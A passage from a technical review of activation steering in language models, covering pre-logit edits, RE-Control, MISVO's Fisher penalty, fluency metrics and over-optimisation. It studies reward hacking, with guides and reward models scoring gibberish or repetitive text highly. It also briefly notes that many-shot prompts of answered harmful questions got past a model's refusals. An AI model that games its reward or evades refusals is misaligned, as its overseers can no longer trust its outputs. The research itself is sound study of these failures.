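Less frequent edits can stay effective for longer. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B by adding a fixed vector at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer. The vector had the same norm as the hidden state. Without steering, 39 to 47% of paragraphs after the fifth began by expressing doubt, with words such as "Wait". With steering, at most 0.5% did, up to the 50th paragraph, while a random vector of the same norm had almost no effect. On a similar set of 120 questions, the model's accuracy was 95.8% with steering and 92.5% without. The edits touched only a few per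 cent of the tokens, so most of the cache came from unedited states. That may explain why the text degraded less than in the conversations.

### The pre-logit state

No layer lies above the pre-logit state, so an edit there can change only the token probabilities. Write pᵢ for token i's original probability and zᵢ for its original score, so that pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ). Adding u to the state h adds (Wu)ᵢ to the score, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

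exp(zᵢ + (Wu)ᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) · exp((Wu)ᵢ)

After dividing by the total, the steered probability is

p̃ᵢ = pᵢ exp((Wu)ᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp((Wu)ⱼ)

The edit thus multiplies each token's original probability by exp((Wu)ᵢ) and rescales the results to add up to one. (If the program edits the state before the final normalisation, the scores no longer change by exactly Wu, but the edit still affects only the current token's probabilities.)

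The next step starts from the drawn token and the unedited cache. Kanai and colleagues accordingly write the pre-logit state as a function of the past tokens alone. Suppose a steered run and an unsteered run have the same text so far and both draw "Sorry". Their caches and pre-logit states are then identical, however large the perturbation was. The edit can affect the rest of the response only by changing which token the program draws.

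Kong and colleagues suggest that RE-Control combines well with prompting because editing activations is "more flexible than merely changing the final token probability". In their general formulation, this is true. It has separate perturbations for the pre-logit state and the cache:

yₜ ~ softmax(W(oₜ + uᵒₜ))

Hₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁ = LM(yₜ, Hₜ + uᴴₜ)

Here uᴴₜ passes through the whole network and can affect later tokens directly. In the version they tested, uᴴₜ is zero, so the edit changes only the token probabilities. They expect that editing the cache as well would improve the results, but the value function would then have to accept a cache that grows with the text. To handle this, they propose comparing a learned query vector with all the keys and using the results to combine the values into one fixed-size vector, which the value function would take as input along with oₜ.

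The tested version is less flexible than guided decoding in one respect. Guided decoding can give each token any bonus, but the bonuses from a pre-logit edit must have the form Wu, where u has 4,096 numbers and Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Two words with nearly the same row in W get nearly the same bonus, so the edit can't strongly favour one over the other. This may help when the words are interchangeable, because raising the score of "great" also raises the score of "wonderful".

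The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so a method that could set every next-token distribution freely could produce any distribution over responses. Control by reweighting is therefore not weak in principle, and the quality of the steering depends on how well the method chooses the weights.

RE-Control and prefix-scored decoding compute token bonuses differently. After one small step from u = 0, RE-Control's bonus for token i is α wᵢ · ∇V(o), where wᵢ is the token's row in W, so the bonus is large when wᵢ points in a similar direction to the gradient. This gives bonuses for the whole vocabulary at once, but they are computed without trying any of the tokens. Prefix-scored decoding appends each candidate token and evaluates the resulting text. If "Sure" would lead to a bad outcome in a particular conversation, prefix-scored decoding can detect that from the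 value after "Sure", whereas RE-Control uses only the slope of V before the word.

### When the score rises more than the text changes

A small example shows how V can rise without much effect on the text. Suppose the pre-logit state has two numbers and starts at (0, 0), and the vocabulary has three words. Their rows in W are (1, 1) for "good", (0, 1) for "fine" and (−1, 1) for "bad". All three scores are zero, so each word has a probability of 33.3%.

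Let the value function be V(h) = h₁ + 2h₂. Its gradient is (1, 2), and one step of size 0.5 gives u = (0.5, 1). V rises from 0 to 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5. The scores change as follows:

| Word | Bonus (Wu)ᵢ | Multiplier exp((Wu)ᵢ) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 4.48 | 33.3% | 50.6% |
| fine | 0 + 1 = 1.0 | 2.72 | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| bad | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | 1.65 | 33.3% | 18.6% |

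The change in h₂ adds 1 to every score, which does not change the softmax probabilities. Moving only h₁, with u = (0.5, 0), would therefore give the same probabilities but raise V by only 0.5. The other 2.0 of the original 2.5 increase came from a direction that has no effect on the text.

A value function can easily learn to depend on such a direction. For example, if h₂ is high when the user's question is harmless, V will learn a large weight on h₂, even though steering can't change the question.

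In a real model, few directions are likely to leave every probability exactly unchanged, but some probably have very little effect. For example, if the program edits the state before the final normalisation, lengthening the vector without turning it has little effect, because the normalisation rescales it. An edit at a middle layer that has no effect on the current token might still matter, because later tokens can attend to it, but such an edit to the pre-logit state does nothing.

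A step along the gradient may therefore raise V a lot while barely changing the response. Comparing the rise in V with the change in token probabilities would reveal this. Kong and colleagues report the rewards of finished responses, which measure success better than V does but don't show how much of each perturbation had no effect on the output.

### Predicting value and driving behaviour

At a middle layer, researchers can't calculate the effect of a direction from W alone, so they have to measure it. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measures it in models acting as agents, which choose a series of actions toward a goal. The paper uses Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-20B, and the last two are larger than most models in steering research.

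One task was to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid within 24 moves. The model saw only the four neighbouring cells at each step, but the prompt listed everything it had discovered so far. The other task was WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model had 15 steps to find and buy a product that matched an instruction. The models often got into loops. On the grid, the 7B model reached the goal in 12.6% of episodes, and 81.2% of its episodes contained a loop.

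Luo and colleagues asked whether the hidden states contained the information needed to make better choices. On the grid, they defined a move's value by the length of the shortest remaining path on the map discovered so far. They trained a linear readout to predict the values of all four moves from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. In WebShop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times and averaging the rewards. A linear classifier then used the difference between two products' hidden states to predict which product had the higher value.

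They then compared the readout's favourite action with the model's choice:

| Share of decisions (%) | Readout right, model wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3 | 39.6 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5 | 62.2 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2 | 64.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9 | 40.4 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8 | 42.5 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The reverse case, where the model was right and the readout wrong, made up at most 1.8% of decisions on the grid and 12.7% in WebShop. Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation. In WebShop, the 7B model's readout was right in 83% of cases where the model chose well and 86% where it chose badly, so the readout's accuracy hardly depended on whether the model chose well.

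A successful readout doesn't prove that the model itself computes these values. The hidden state may contain the positions of the goal and the obstacles, and training on the right answers may teach the readout to combine them into a value that the model never uses. Luo and colleagues partly address this by showing that the readout also works where an obstacle forces a detour and straight-line distance would mislead. In WebShop, some of the model's "wrong" choices may matter little, because the comparison includes pairs of products with nearly equal estimated values.

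In the test that matters more for steering, Luo and colleagues pushed the hidden state in the direction that raises the readout's value for the better-rated action, as a linear guide would. With the perturbation size implied by the readout, the model's preference between the two actions barely changed at any layer. Larger perturbations in the same direction worked at some layers, but not consistently across tasks.

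They compared this with Natural Value Transport (NVT), which learns how hidden states differ when values differ. On the grid, they ran the model on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was free in one and blocked in the other. In WebShop, they compared two products on the same page. They then fitted a matrix B to predict the change in hidden state Δh from the change in value Δv, by minimising

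Σᵢ wᵢ ‖Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖²

where wᵢ is the weight of each comparison and λ discourages large entries in B. To change the values by δv, the program adds Bδv to the state. NVT shifted the model's preferences more consistently, mainly in the later layers. Random directions and shuffled versions of NVT, with perturbations of the same length, didn't reproduce this pattern.

A readout's gradient can differ from the direction the state moves when the value changes. Suppose h₁ is the value plus an unrelated quantity n, and h₂ is just n. The best readout is h₁ − h₂, which recovers the value exactly and has gradient (1, −1). But when the value rises by 1, the state moves by (1, 0). If the layers above choose an action according to h₁ + h₂, a step along the gradient has no effect on the choice, while a step along (1, 0) does.

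Luo and colleagues also combined the readout and NVT in a closed loop. At each decision, they used the readout to pick the better action and NVT to push the model toward it.

| Outcome | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Grid success, Qwen2.5-7B (%) | 14 | 30 |
| Grid success, GPT-OSS-20B (%) | 58 | 64 |
| Grid success, Qwen2.5-32B (%) | 59 | 68 |
| WebShop reward, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.473 | 0.501 |
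| WebShop reward, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| WebShop reward, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.358 | 0.452 |

All six outcomes improved. With 100 maps per model, the 16-point gain for the 7B model is unlikely to be chance, but the gains of 6 and 9 points could be. The readout for the 7B model picked the best move in about 98% of decisions, yet steering raised the model's success rate to only 30%, so much of the information in the readout still didn't affect the model's choices. The closed-loop test didn't include a version that pushed along the readout direction, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement depended on NVT.

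These results show that a guide's accuracy on ordinary hidden states is poor evidence that its gradient will change behaviour. They don't rule out gradient steering with a value function. RE-Control improved win rates using a nonlinear guide and editing the pre-logit state, where an edit directly affects the next token.

Vitenko found a similar problem with reasoning. A probe could predict whether the model was about to make a useful check, one that corrects a wrong answer. It ranked a random useful case above a random other case 84% of the time. But neither of two attempts to steer more selectively improved the balance between accuracy and length. On competition problems, the unselective version lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points.

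## Limiting the damage to fluency

A perturbation large enough to change what a model writes can also ruin the text. Training fits each layer to the states that the layers below it produce from real text, and nothing in training determines what the layer does with very different states. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that with fixed steering vectors, the states drift away from natural ones in length or direction as the strength grows or as edits add up over many tokens. In its experiments, the steering effect levelled off at high strengths, while perplexity and repetition rose sharply.

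### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) asked in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* whether any prompt could produce the same hidden states as steering. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context window, so there are only finitely many prompts, and each gives one state at a given layer and position. These states are isolated points in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered state has zero probability of exactly matching any of them, whether the steering vector is random or the difference between two sets of average activations. Someone could design a vector to reach a chosen point at one token, but the states would almost surely diverge at the next.

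Mishra and colleagues also tested whether prompts could reproduce steered states in three chat models of 0.5 to about 1 billion parameters. Their search tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until one reproduces the given state. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary states but failed at the first token for every steered prompt. When they instead chose the token with the nearest state at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, which produced the unsteered response. Prompts with 32 to 64 examples of answered harmful questions got past a model's refusals, as steering does, but their states were further from the steered ones than the plain prompt's were. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a model's weakness under steering is not evidence that a user could exploit it through prompts.

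The theorem doesn't explain the loss of fluency, because it also applies to a tiny vector with no visible effect on the text. Many of the steered responses in the experiments were readable. Fluency depends on how far the state moves and in which direction, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work. The proof also covers only vectors that stay the same from token to token, not perturbations that a guide recomputes.

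The direction of steering can greatly affect how much fluency is lost. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) steered a model along directions associated with deception and measured its perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At the same strength, one direction gave a perplexity of 14 and another gave 276, while random vectors left perplexity near the unsteered level. The later layers are probably much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

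An edit to the pre-logit state changes only the token probabilities, so the KL divergence measures its whole immediate effect. An edit to the cache or a middle layer can also damage later tokens, which the KL divergence at the current token may not reflect.

### What the fluency measures miss

In PPLM's sentiment experiment, gradients alone lowered human ratings of fluency by 0.75 points without raising perplexity. That drop is more than four standard errors. Perplexity varied so much between texts (standard deviation about 34) that even a rise of several points could have been chance. For positive sentiment, fluency fell from 3.41 to 2.74 while perplexity fell from 44.3 to 42.3.

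Perplexity can also understate fluency. Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with a GPT-2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned by reinforcement learning to write positive text. The fine-tuned model's texts had a perplexity of 217, but annotators rated their fluency at 3.16, higher than the 2.74 they gave texts produced with PPLM's gradients alone.

Newer models show both kinds of failure, repetition and incoherence. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) added emotion vectors to nine models of up to 3 billion parameters and compared a weak setting with one ten times as strong. With the stronger setting, perplexity on the chat version of Gemma-3 1B fell from 60.5 to 19.6 because the text became repetitive, with phrases such as "contentment contentment". On the base version of Llama-3.2 3B, it rose from 14.9 to 1,870 as the text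 became incoherent. Ruined text can therefore have either a low or a high perplexity. The base version of Gemma-2 2B had an even larger relative fall than Gemma-3, from 29.8 to 5.0, yet Jeong classes its output as coherent.

When the steering is mild, perplexity and ratings may agree. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), average perplexity rose from 2.27 to 2.48, and GPT-4o's fluency rating fell from 4.16 to 3.98 out of 5. Another way to avoid the repetition problem is to measure the steered model's perplexity on ordinary text, as in the deception experiment. Repetitive output can't lower that figure, but the figure doesn't directly measure the fluency of the text the model writes.

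N-gram diversity is better at catching repetition. Entesari and colleagues compute it as

(1 − rep₂)(1 − rep₃)(1 − rep₄)

where repₙ is the share of n-word sequences in a response that repeat earlier ones. If 10% of the pairs, 5% of the triples and 2% of the quadruples are repeats, diversity is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.84. A response that says "experiment" over and over scores close to zero, but a random list of different words scores 1. Long responses also tend to score lower, because they have more chances to repeat a phrase.

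Changes in diversity don't explain PPLM's loss of fluency. In the combined sentiment results, gradient steering lowered the diversity score Dist-1 from 0.37 to 0.33. In the breakdown by sentiment, Dist-1 rose to 0.45 for both positive and negative texts, but annotators still rated both less fluent.

Coherence, the similarity in meaning between prompt and response, can be used to detect off-topic responses. However, a response that copies the prompt gets a perfect score, and a sensible refusal may score low because it shares few words with the question. Entesari and colleagues note that neither diversity nor coherence can show that a response is accurate or that its distribution is close to the original model's.

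Human readers can notice all of these faults, but their ratings are slow to collect and depend on what they are asked to rate. An annotator who rates only fluency may give a high score to a well-written text about chickenpox when the topic was supposed to be chicken. A language-model judge is cheaper, and the GPT-4o judge above had instructions to ignore content. A win rate combines fluency and content, so better content can hide a loss of fluency.

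### Ways to restrain the edit

RE-Control limits the number and size of the steps, which takes little compute. With raw gradients, however, the same settings can move the hidden state far for one prompt and hardly at all for another. PPLM normalises its updates, which firmly limits how far the state can move. Both methods require the user to find good settings by trial and error, and both treat steps of the same length alike, whatever their effect on the text.

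A penalty on the squared length of u lets the guide make a larger edit where the predicted gain is worth it. It also comes with a guarantee for edits to the pre-logit state:

KL(p̃ ‖ p) ≤ ½ ‖Wu‖² ≤ ½ σ² ‖u‖²

Here σ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A short enough perturbation is therefore safe, but a long one can be too. In the earlier example with the words "good", "fine" and "bad", the bound with σ is 1.875, while the actual KL divergence is 0.078. A length penalty strong enough to keep the bound low would rule out many useful edits.

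A KL penalty, such as the one in PPLM's updates, discourages changes in the token probabilities instead. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) takes a related approach for fixed vectors. It derives a bound on how much a vector of a given strength can change the output distribution, and uses the bound to choose the strength.

PPLM also mixes the steered distribution with the original by a geometric mean. For a pre-logit edit, this turns out to be the same as shortening the perturbation. Since p̃ᵢ is proportional to pᵢ exp((Wu)ᵢ),

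p̃ᵢ^γ pᵢ^(1−γ) ∝ pᵢ exp(γ(Wu)ᵢ)

which is the distribution that γu would have produced. Mixing with γ = 0.9 would just make RE-Control's edit 10% shorter. In PPLM it does more than that, because the edit passes through the whole network before it reaches the probabilities. But mixing affects only the choice of the next token and leaves the shifted cache as it is.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) show in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that this kind of mixing favours words that are plausible under both distributions. Halfway between a state that predicts "Paris" and one that predicts "Berlin", both names become less likely, and words that suit either context, such as "the", become more likely. A geometric mean therefore protects against tokens to which the original model assigns very low probability, but it can also favour bland ones.

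Pref-CTRL applies a regulariser during training, which Ashrafi and colleagues included partly to preserve fluency. Diversity and coherence were similar to RE-Control's, so by those measures there was little loss of fluency to prevent.

### The Fisher penalty

Entesari and colleagues' method, Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO), uses a penalty that approximates the KL divergence but is as easy to differentiate as the squared length. Let δ = Wu be the change in the logits. Suppose the program makes this change gradually, and let p(τ) be the distribution after a fraction τ of it. The KL divergence from the original then grows at a rate of τ times the variance of δ over tokens drawn from p(τ). Adding up the growth from τ = 0 to τ = 1 gives an exact formula:

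KL(p̃ ‖ p) = ∫₀¹ τ Var_p(τ)(δ) dτ

If the edit is small, p(τ) stays close to p and the variance hardly changes along the way. The integral of τ from 0 to 1 is ½, so

KL(p̃ ‖ p) ≈ ½ Var_p(δ) = ½ [Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ)²]

Substituting Wu for δ turns this into

KL(p̃ ‖ p) ≈ ½ uᵀFu, with F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a distribution is to small changes in its parameters, in this case the pre-logit state.

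The variance form explains why this penalty works better than one based on length. A bonus shared by every token has zero variance, so it adds nothing to the penalty. Differences between bonuses increase the penalty, and they count more for tokens the model was likely to draw.

In the three-word example, the perturbation (0.5, 1) gave "good", "fine" and "bad" bonuses of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Each word had a probability of one third, so the variance of the bonuses is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3, or 0.167. Half of that, 0.083, is the estimate of the KL divergence. The table compares this estimate with the exact KL divergence and the length penalty, for this perturbation and three others.

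| Perturbation u | Exact KL | Fisher estimate | Half the squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 0.078 | 0.083 | 0.625 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.078 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0.66 | 1.33 | 2 |

The first two perturbations have the same effect on the text, but the length penalty is five times as high for the first. The third has no effect on the text but still incurs a substantial length penalty.

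The last row shows that the Fisher estimate can be too high for a large edit, but it can also be far too low. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001, and the edit raises the second token's logit by 10. The second token's probability rises to about 0.96, and the KL divergence is 6.4. The Fisher estimate is only 0.05, because it weights the logit increase by the token's original probability. This is a serious weakness for protecting fluency, since the tokens that spoil a text are often ones to which the original model gave very low probabilities.

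### Using the same matrix to choose a direction

A penalty limits an edit that the guide has already proposed, but the Fisher matrix F can also help choose the edit's direction. Park and colleagues start from a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the pre-logit state. They look for the edit that raises the probe's score to a given level with the smallest KL divergence. Their solution, dual steering, adds the probe's direction to the probability-weighted average of W's rows, then finds the pre-logit state that produces this new average. For a small step, this is equivalent to multiplying the probe's direction by the inverse of F, so the edit favours directions that disturb the distribution less.

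If the text is "He is my" and the user wants female words instead of male ones, an ideal edit would move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". In one example with Gemma-3-4B, ordinary steering from "maintain" to "maintains" gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way. Dual steering moved the probability directly from one verb form to the other.

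*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended this to earlier layers. If J describes how a small change at an earlier layer changes the pre-logit state, the matrix there is JᵀFJ. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) derives the same matrix. Wang and colleagues tested their method on changes in verb form, such as "run" to "runs", and measured how much the probabilities of other words shifted for the same change in the verb. The median reduction in this side effect, relative to five other steering methods, was 1.4- to 6.5-fold on GPT-2 Small and 1.8- to 3.6-fold at the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

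CAA still had the smaller side effect in about 30% of cases. When Wang and colleagues replaced the matrix in their method with ordinary length, the side effect grew by a median factor of 1.3 to 2.5, so the matrix does contribute to the result. But the test covers only a single next token and simple grammatical changes, so it doesn't show that a long response stays fluent.

### How MISVO finds its perturbations

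Instead of relying on a value function, MISVO samples many complete responses to the same prompt and uses their rewards to improve the perturbations. It keeps a separate perturbation uₜ for each position t in the response, all starting at zero, and repeats the following steps:

1. Sample K responses from the model with the current perturbations.
2. Score each complete response.
3. At each position, estimate which change to uₜ would raise the expected reward.
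4. Subtract the gradient of the Fisher penalty and update all the perturbations.

After N rounds, it returns the response with the highest reward from any round. The estimate in the third step is

gₜ = (1/K) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄ᵢ) Wᵀ(e_yₜ − pₜ)

Rᵢ is the reward of response i, and R̄ᵢ is the average reward of the others. The vector e_yₜ has a 1 for the token sampled at position t of response i and zeros elsewhere, and pₜ is the distribution it was sampled from. Moving uₜ along Wᵀ(e_yₜ − pₜ) makes that token more likely. The formula therefore raises the probability of tokens in responses that scored above the others' average and lowers it for tokens in responses that scored below.

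Suppose K is 2 and the two responses have rewards of 7 and 3. Subtracting the other response's reward from each gives +4 and −4. If the first response began with "Sorry" and the second with "Sure", the distribution terms cancel and g₁ is 2(w_Sorry − w_Sure), where each w is the word's row in W. The model will then sample "Sorry" more often in the next round.

The same reward difference applies to every token in a response, including those that had nothing to do with the result, so the estimate is noisy. But MISVO never differentiates the reward, so it works with a reward model that only returns a number, or with a program that runs tests on generated code.

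The full update is

uₜ ← uₜ + η (gₜ − λF̄ₜuₜ)

where η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F̄ₜ is the average Fisher matrix at position t over the first round's responses, which come from the unmodified model because every uₜ is still zero. The program doesn't need to build this matrix. It can multiply uₜ by W, weight the results by the probabilities, and multiply by Wᵀ.

The true gradient of the KL divergence for a whole response has another term, because changing the current token also changes the text that later perturbations act on, and so how far they move the model. MISVO leaves this term out and keeps F̄ₜ fixed as the perturbations grow. Entesari and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks with the square of the perturbations' size. The approximation is therefore good for small perturbations, but the proof doesn't guarantee this for large ones.

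MISVO also differs from the closed loop of RE-Control in that it uses feedback between rounds rather than between tokens. Within a round, u₄₀ is the same vector in every response, even if the fortieth token falls in an apology in one response and in the middle of a list in another.

### How far MISVO moved the model

Entesari and colleagues compared penalties on 100 SHP prompts with LFM2.5-1.2B, a small open model. The steering methods and best-of-N each had 256 responses per prompt, which MISVO split into 16 rounds of 16. AISP, from Kanai and colleagues, also edits the pre-logit state, but it samples random perturbations and combines them with weights based on their rewards.

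| Method | Reward of best response | Final length of u | Final KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO, Fisher penalty | 9.60 | 339.9 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 474.6 | 162.2 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459.3 | 120.1 |
| Squared-length penalty | 8.39 | 48.3 | 0.92 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,631.7 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | – | – |

The KL figures are sums over all the tokens in a response. Responses have at most 512 tokens, so MISVO's 47.5 averages at least 0.09 per token, similar to the change in the three-word example. Without a penalty, the average is at least 0.32.

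The Fisher penalty reduced the length of the perturbation u by 28% and the KL divergence by 71%. If the penalty had only shortened u, the quadratic formula would predict a fall in KL divergence of about 49%. The larger actual fall suggests that the penalty also turned u toward directions with less effect on the distribution, as intended.

The rewards are less certain. They vary by about 3 points between prompts, so each average has a standard error of about 0.3. MISVO's lead of 0.29 over steering with no penalty could therefore be chance. With the length penalty, the model hardly changed, so choosing the best of 256 of its responses should have given about the same reward as best-of-256 without steering. It gave 0.5 less, which may also be chance.

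The comparison also doesn't show that a length penalty is inherently worse. Setting λ to 1 doesn't make the penalties equally strong, and at that setting the length penalty stopped nearly all steering. A weaker length penalty might have reached a KL divergence near 47.5 with a higher reward. Settling this would require varying λ for each penalty and comparing the rewards at equal KL.

Oddly, penalising the KL divergence directly led to a lower reward and a higher KL divergence than penalising an approximation of it. The reward was lower again in a test on 500 prompts, at 8.35 against 9.26. Entesari and colleagues don't identify the cause, but it may be noise in the estimated gradient, which they chose the Fisher penalty partly to avoid. In the same test, recomputing the Fisher matrix from steered responses lowered the reward to 9.06, and also updating its token probabilities lowered it to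 8.92. If accuracy were the main advantage of the Fisher penalty, these versions should have done at least as well.

The KL measurement also has limits. Entesari and colleagues took responses from the unmodified model and calculated, at each token, how differently the steered model would have continued. They didn't measure the difference on text the steered model writes itself, which may be unusual, and there the difference could be larger or smaller. The measurement also uses the final perturbations, whereas the best response may come from an earlier round with smaller ones.

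No person or language-model judge rated fluency in this comparison. In the 500-prompt test, diversity ranged from 0.710 to 0.725 and coherence from 0.656 to 0.661 across the penalties, too little to distinguish them. MISVO clearly kept the token probabilities closer to the original than steering without a penalty did, but it is still unknown whether readers would find its text more fluent. The rewards are not evidence of this either, because MISVO was optimising for the same reward model that scored the final responses.

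## How the optimiser exploits the guide

Gradient steering searches for hidden states that the guide scores highly. Some of these states lead to better text, but others score highly only because of errors in the guide, and the optimiser can't separate the two using the guide's gradient alone. Over-optimisation sets in when most of the rise in score comes from these errors.

### Why gradients lead to the guide's mistakes

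Training makes a guide's scores roughly accurate at the hidden states in its training data, but steering uses the gradients of those scores, which the training loss doesn't measure. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its training loss or accuracy.

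Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and h₂ is zero throughout the training data. The true value is h₁ − h₂². A guide that computes h₁ and one that computes h₁ + 10h₂ both fit the data perfectly, so training may leave the weight on h₂ near its random starting value. If that weight is 10, the guide's gradient is (1, 10), and a gradient step with step size 0.1 moves the state from (0, 0) to (0.1, 1). The guide's score rises by 10.1, while the true value falls by 0.9.

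Small random errors in many slopes can do similar harm. Suppose the true gradient has length 1 and the guide's gradient has an error of 0.05 in each of its 4,096 slopes. Together these errors form a vector of length 3.2, which is probably almost perpendicular to the true gradient. A step of length 1 along the guide's gradient raises the guide's score by about 3.4 but the true value by only about 0.3.

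The steering loop uses the same calculation as a standard adversarial attack on image classifiers. The attack changes a picture almost imperceptibly so that a classifier mislabels it, by repeatedly moving the picture along the gradient of the classifier's error. The steering loop instead moves a hidden state along the gradient of the guide's score. The attack also keeps the total change within a fixed limit, but RE-Control doesn't.

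Dathathri and colleagues warned that unchecked updates move text into "low probability regions", with both adversarial examples and fooling images in mind. In steering, an adversarial example would be an edit that raises the score but barely changes the text, while a fooling image corresponds to a passage that repeats "experiment". Reward models that score finished text have the same weakness. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), a program given only a reward model's scores learned to produce meaningless text that scored higher than GPT-5's answers.

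### Over-optimisation without gradients

Best-of-N uses no gradients but can also over-optimise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. If ten responses are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

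Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its preferences. As optimisation against a proxy continues, the gold score typically rises at first and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising.

Suppose each response's score is its rank among all responses, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Suppose also that quality equals the score, except that the top tenth of responses have a quality of 0 and score highly by mistake. If the highest-scoring of N randomly sampled responses is selected, its average score is N/(N + 1), and its average quality is N/(N + 1) × 0.9^(N + 1).

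| N | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-N and some related methods, as optimisation increases, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They call this result the "inevitability" of reward hacking, but the result also allows the true reward to rise throughout.

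The theorem doesn't cover gradient steering. Best-of-N can return only what the unmodified model wrote, so it needs many samples to reach a very unusual response, whereas a gradient method can reach an unusual hidden state in a few large steps.

### Three errors

When a value function guides the steering, three different errors can make its prediction too high. Write V̂ for the network's prediction at an edited state. Let V₀ be the average reward if steering stopped there and the unmodified model finished the response, and Vᵤ the average reward if steering continued. Let Q be the quality of the steered responses as people would judge it, on the same scale. Then

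V̂ − Q = (V̂ − V₀) + (V₀ − Vᵤ) + (Vᵤ − Q)

The terms on the right are the value-estimation error, the policy mismatch and the reward-model error. If V̂ is 8, V₀ is 5, Vᵤ is 6 and Q is 4, the prediction is 4 points too high. The value-estimation error adds 3 points, the policy mismatch subtracts 1 because later steering improves the response, and the reward-model error adds 2.

Each error needs a different remedy. Training the value function on edited states would reduce the value-estimation error, and retraining it on steered responses would reduce the policy mismatch. Neither would reduce the reward-model error, because both would teach it to predict the same flawed reward more accurately.

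All three can be measured. One could stop steering at a chosen token, let the unmodified model finish the response many times, and compare the average reward with the prediction. Repeating this with steering on would measure the policy mismatch, and asking people to rate the steered responses would measure the reward-model error.

Evidence on the policy mismatch is the hardest to find, because the steering experiments don't measure it separately. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found a related problem in reinforcement learning, where the hidden states for the same prompt and response changed significantly during training. Fine-tuning the language model would therefore make a guide that reads its hidden states out of date. With pre-logit edits to a frozen model, the mismatch comes only from the different text that steering produces. Edits to the cache or a middle layer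 also change the hidden states themselves.

### What happens with more steps

Kong and colleagues varied RE-Control's step size and number of updates on 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts with Vicuna-7B. The average reward rose and then fell as the step size grew, and it rose, fell and rose again as the number of updates grew. Diversity and coherence dropped to nearly zero, which Kong and colleagues take as evidence of over-optimisation.

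The reward here comes from the model whose scores trained V, so when it falls, that model is giving the responses lower scores, and the fault must lie in V or in the steps. Small enough steps of gradient ascent always raise V, so a falling reward would then mean that V mispredicts the value of the edited states or the effect of later steering on the text. Steps that are too large may overshoot and lower V as well, which is how Kong and colleagues explain the effect of step size. Plotting V next to the reward would show which happened.

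They describe the second rise in reward as a move from one local minimum toward another. If diversity and coherence were near zero at the time, the rise would also suggest a reward-model error, because the reward model would be giving higher scores to repetitive, off-topic text.

Choosing settings by the sum of reward, diversity and coherence only partly protects against this. Diversity and coherence add up to about 1.4 for normal text, so ruined text would still be chosen if its reward were more than 1.4 points higher than that of normal text.

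Ashrafi and colleagues ran a similar test with Pref-CTRL and Hermes 3. The reward peaked at a step size of 0.5 and at 100 steps, and was lower beyond those values. It changed little near the peak, so the exact settings may not matter much within that range.

### When the reward and the judges disagree

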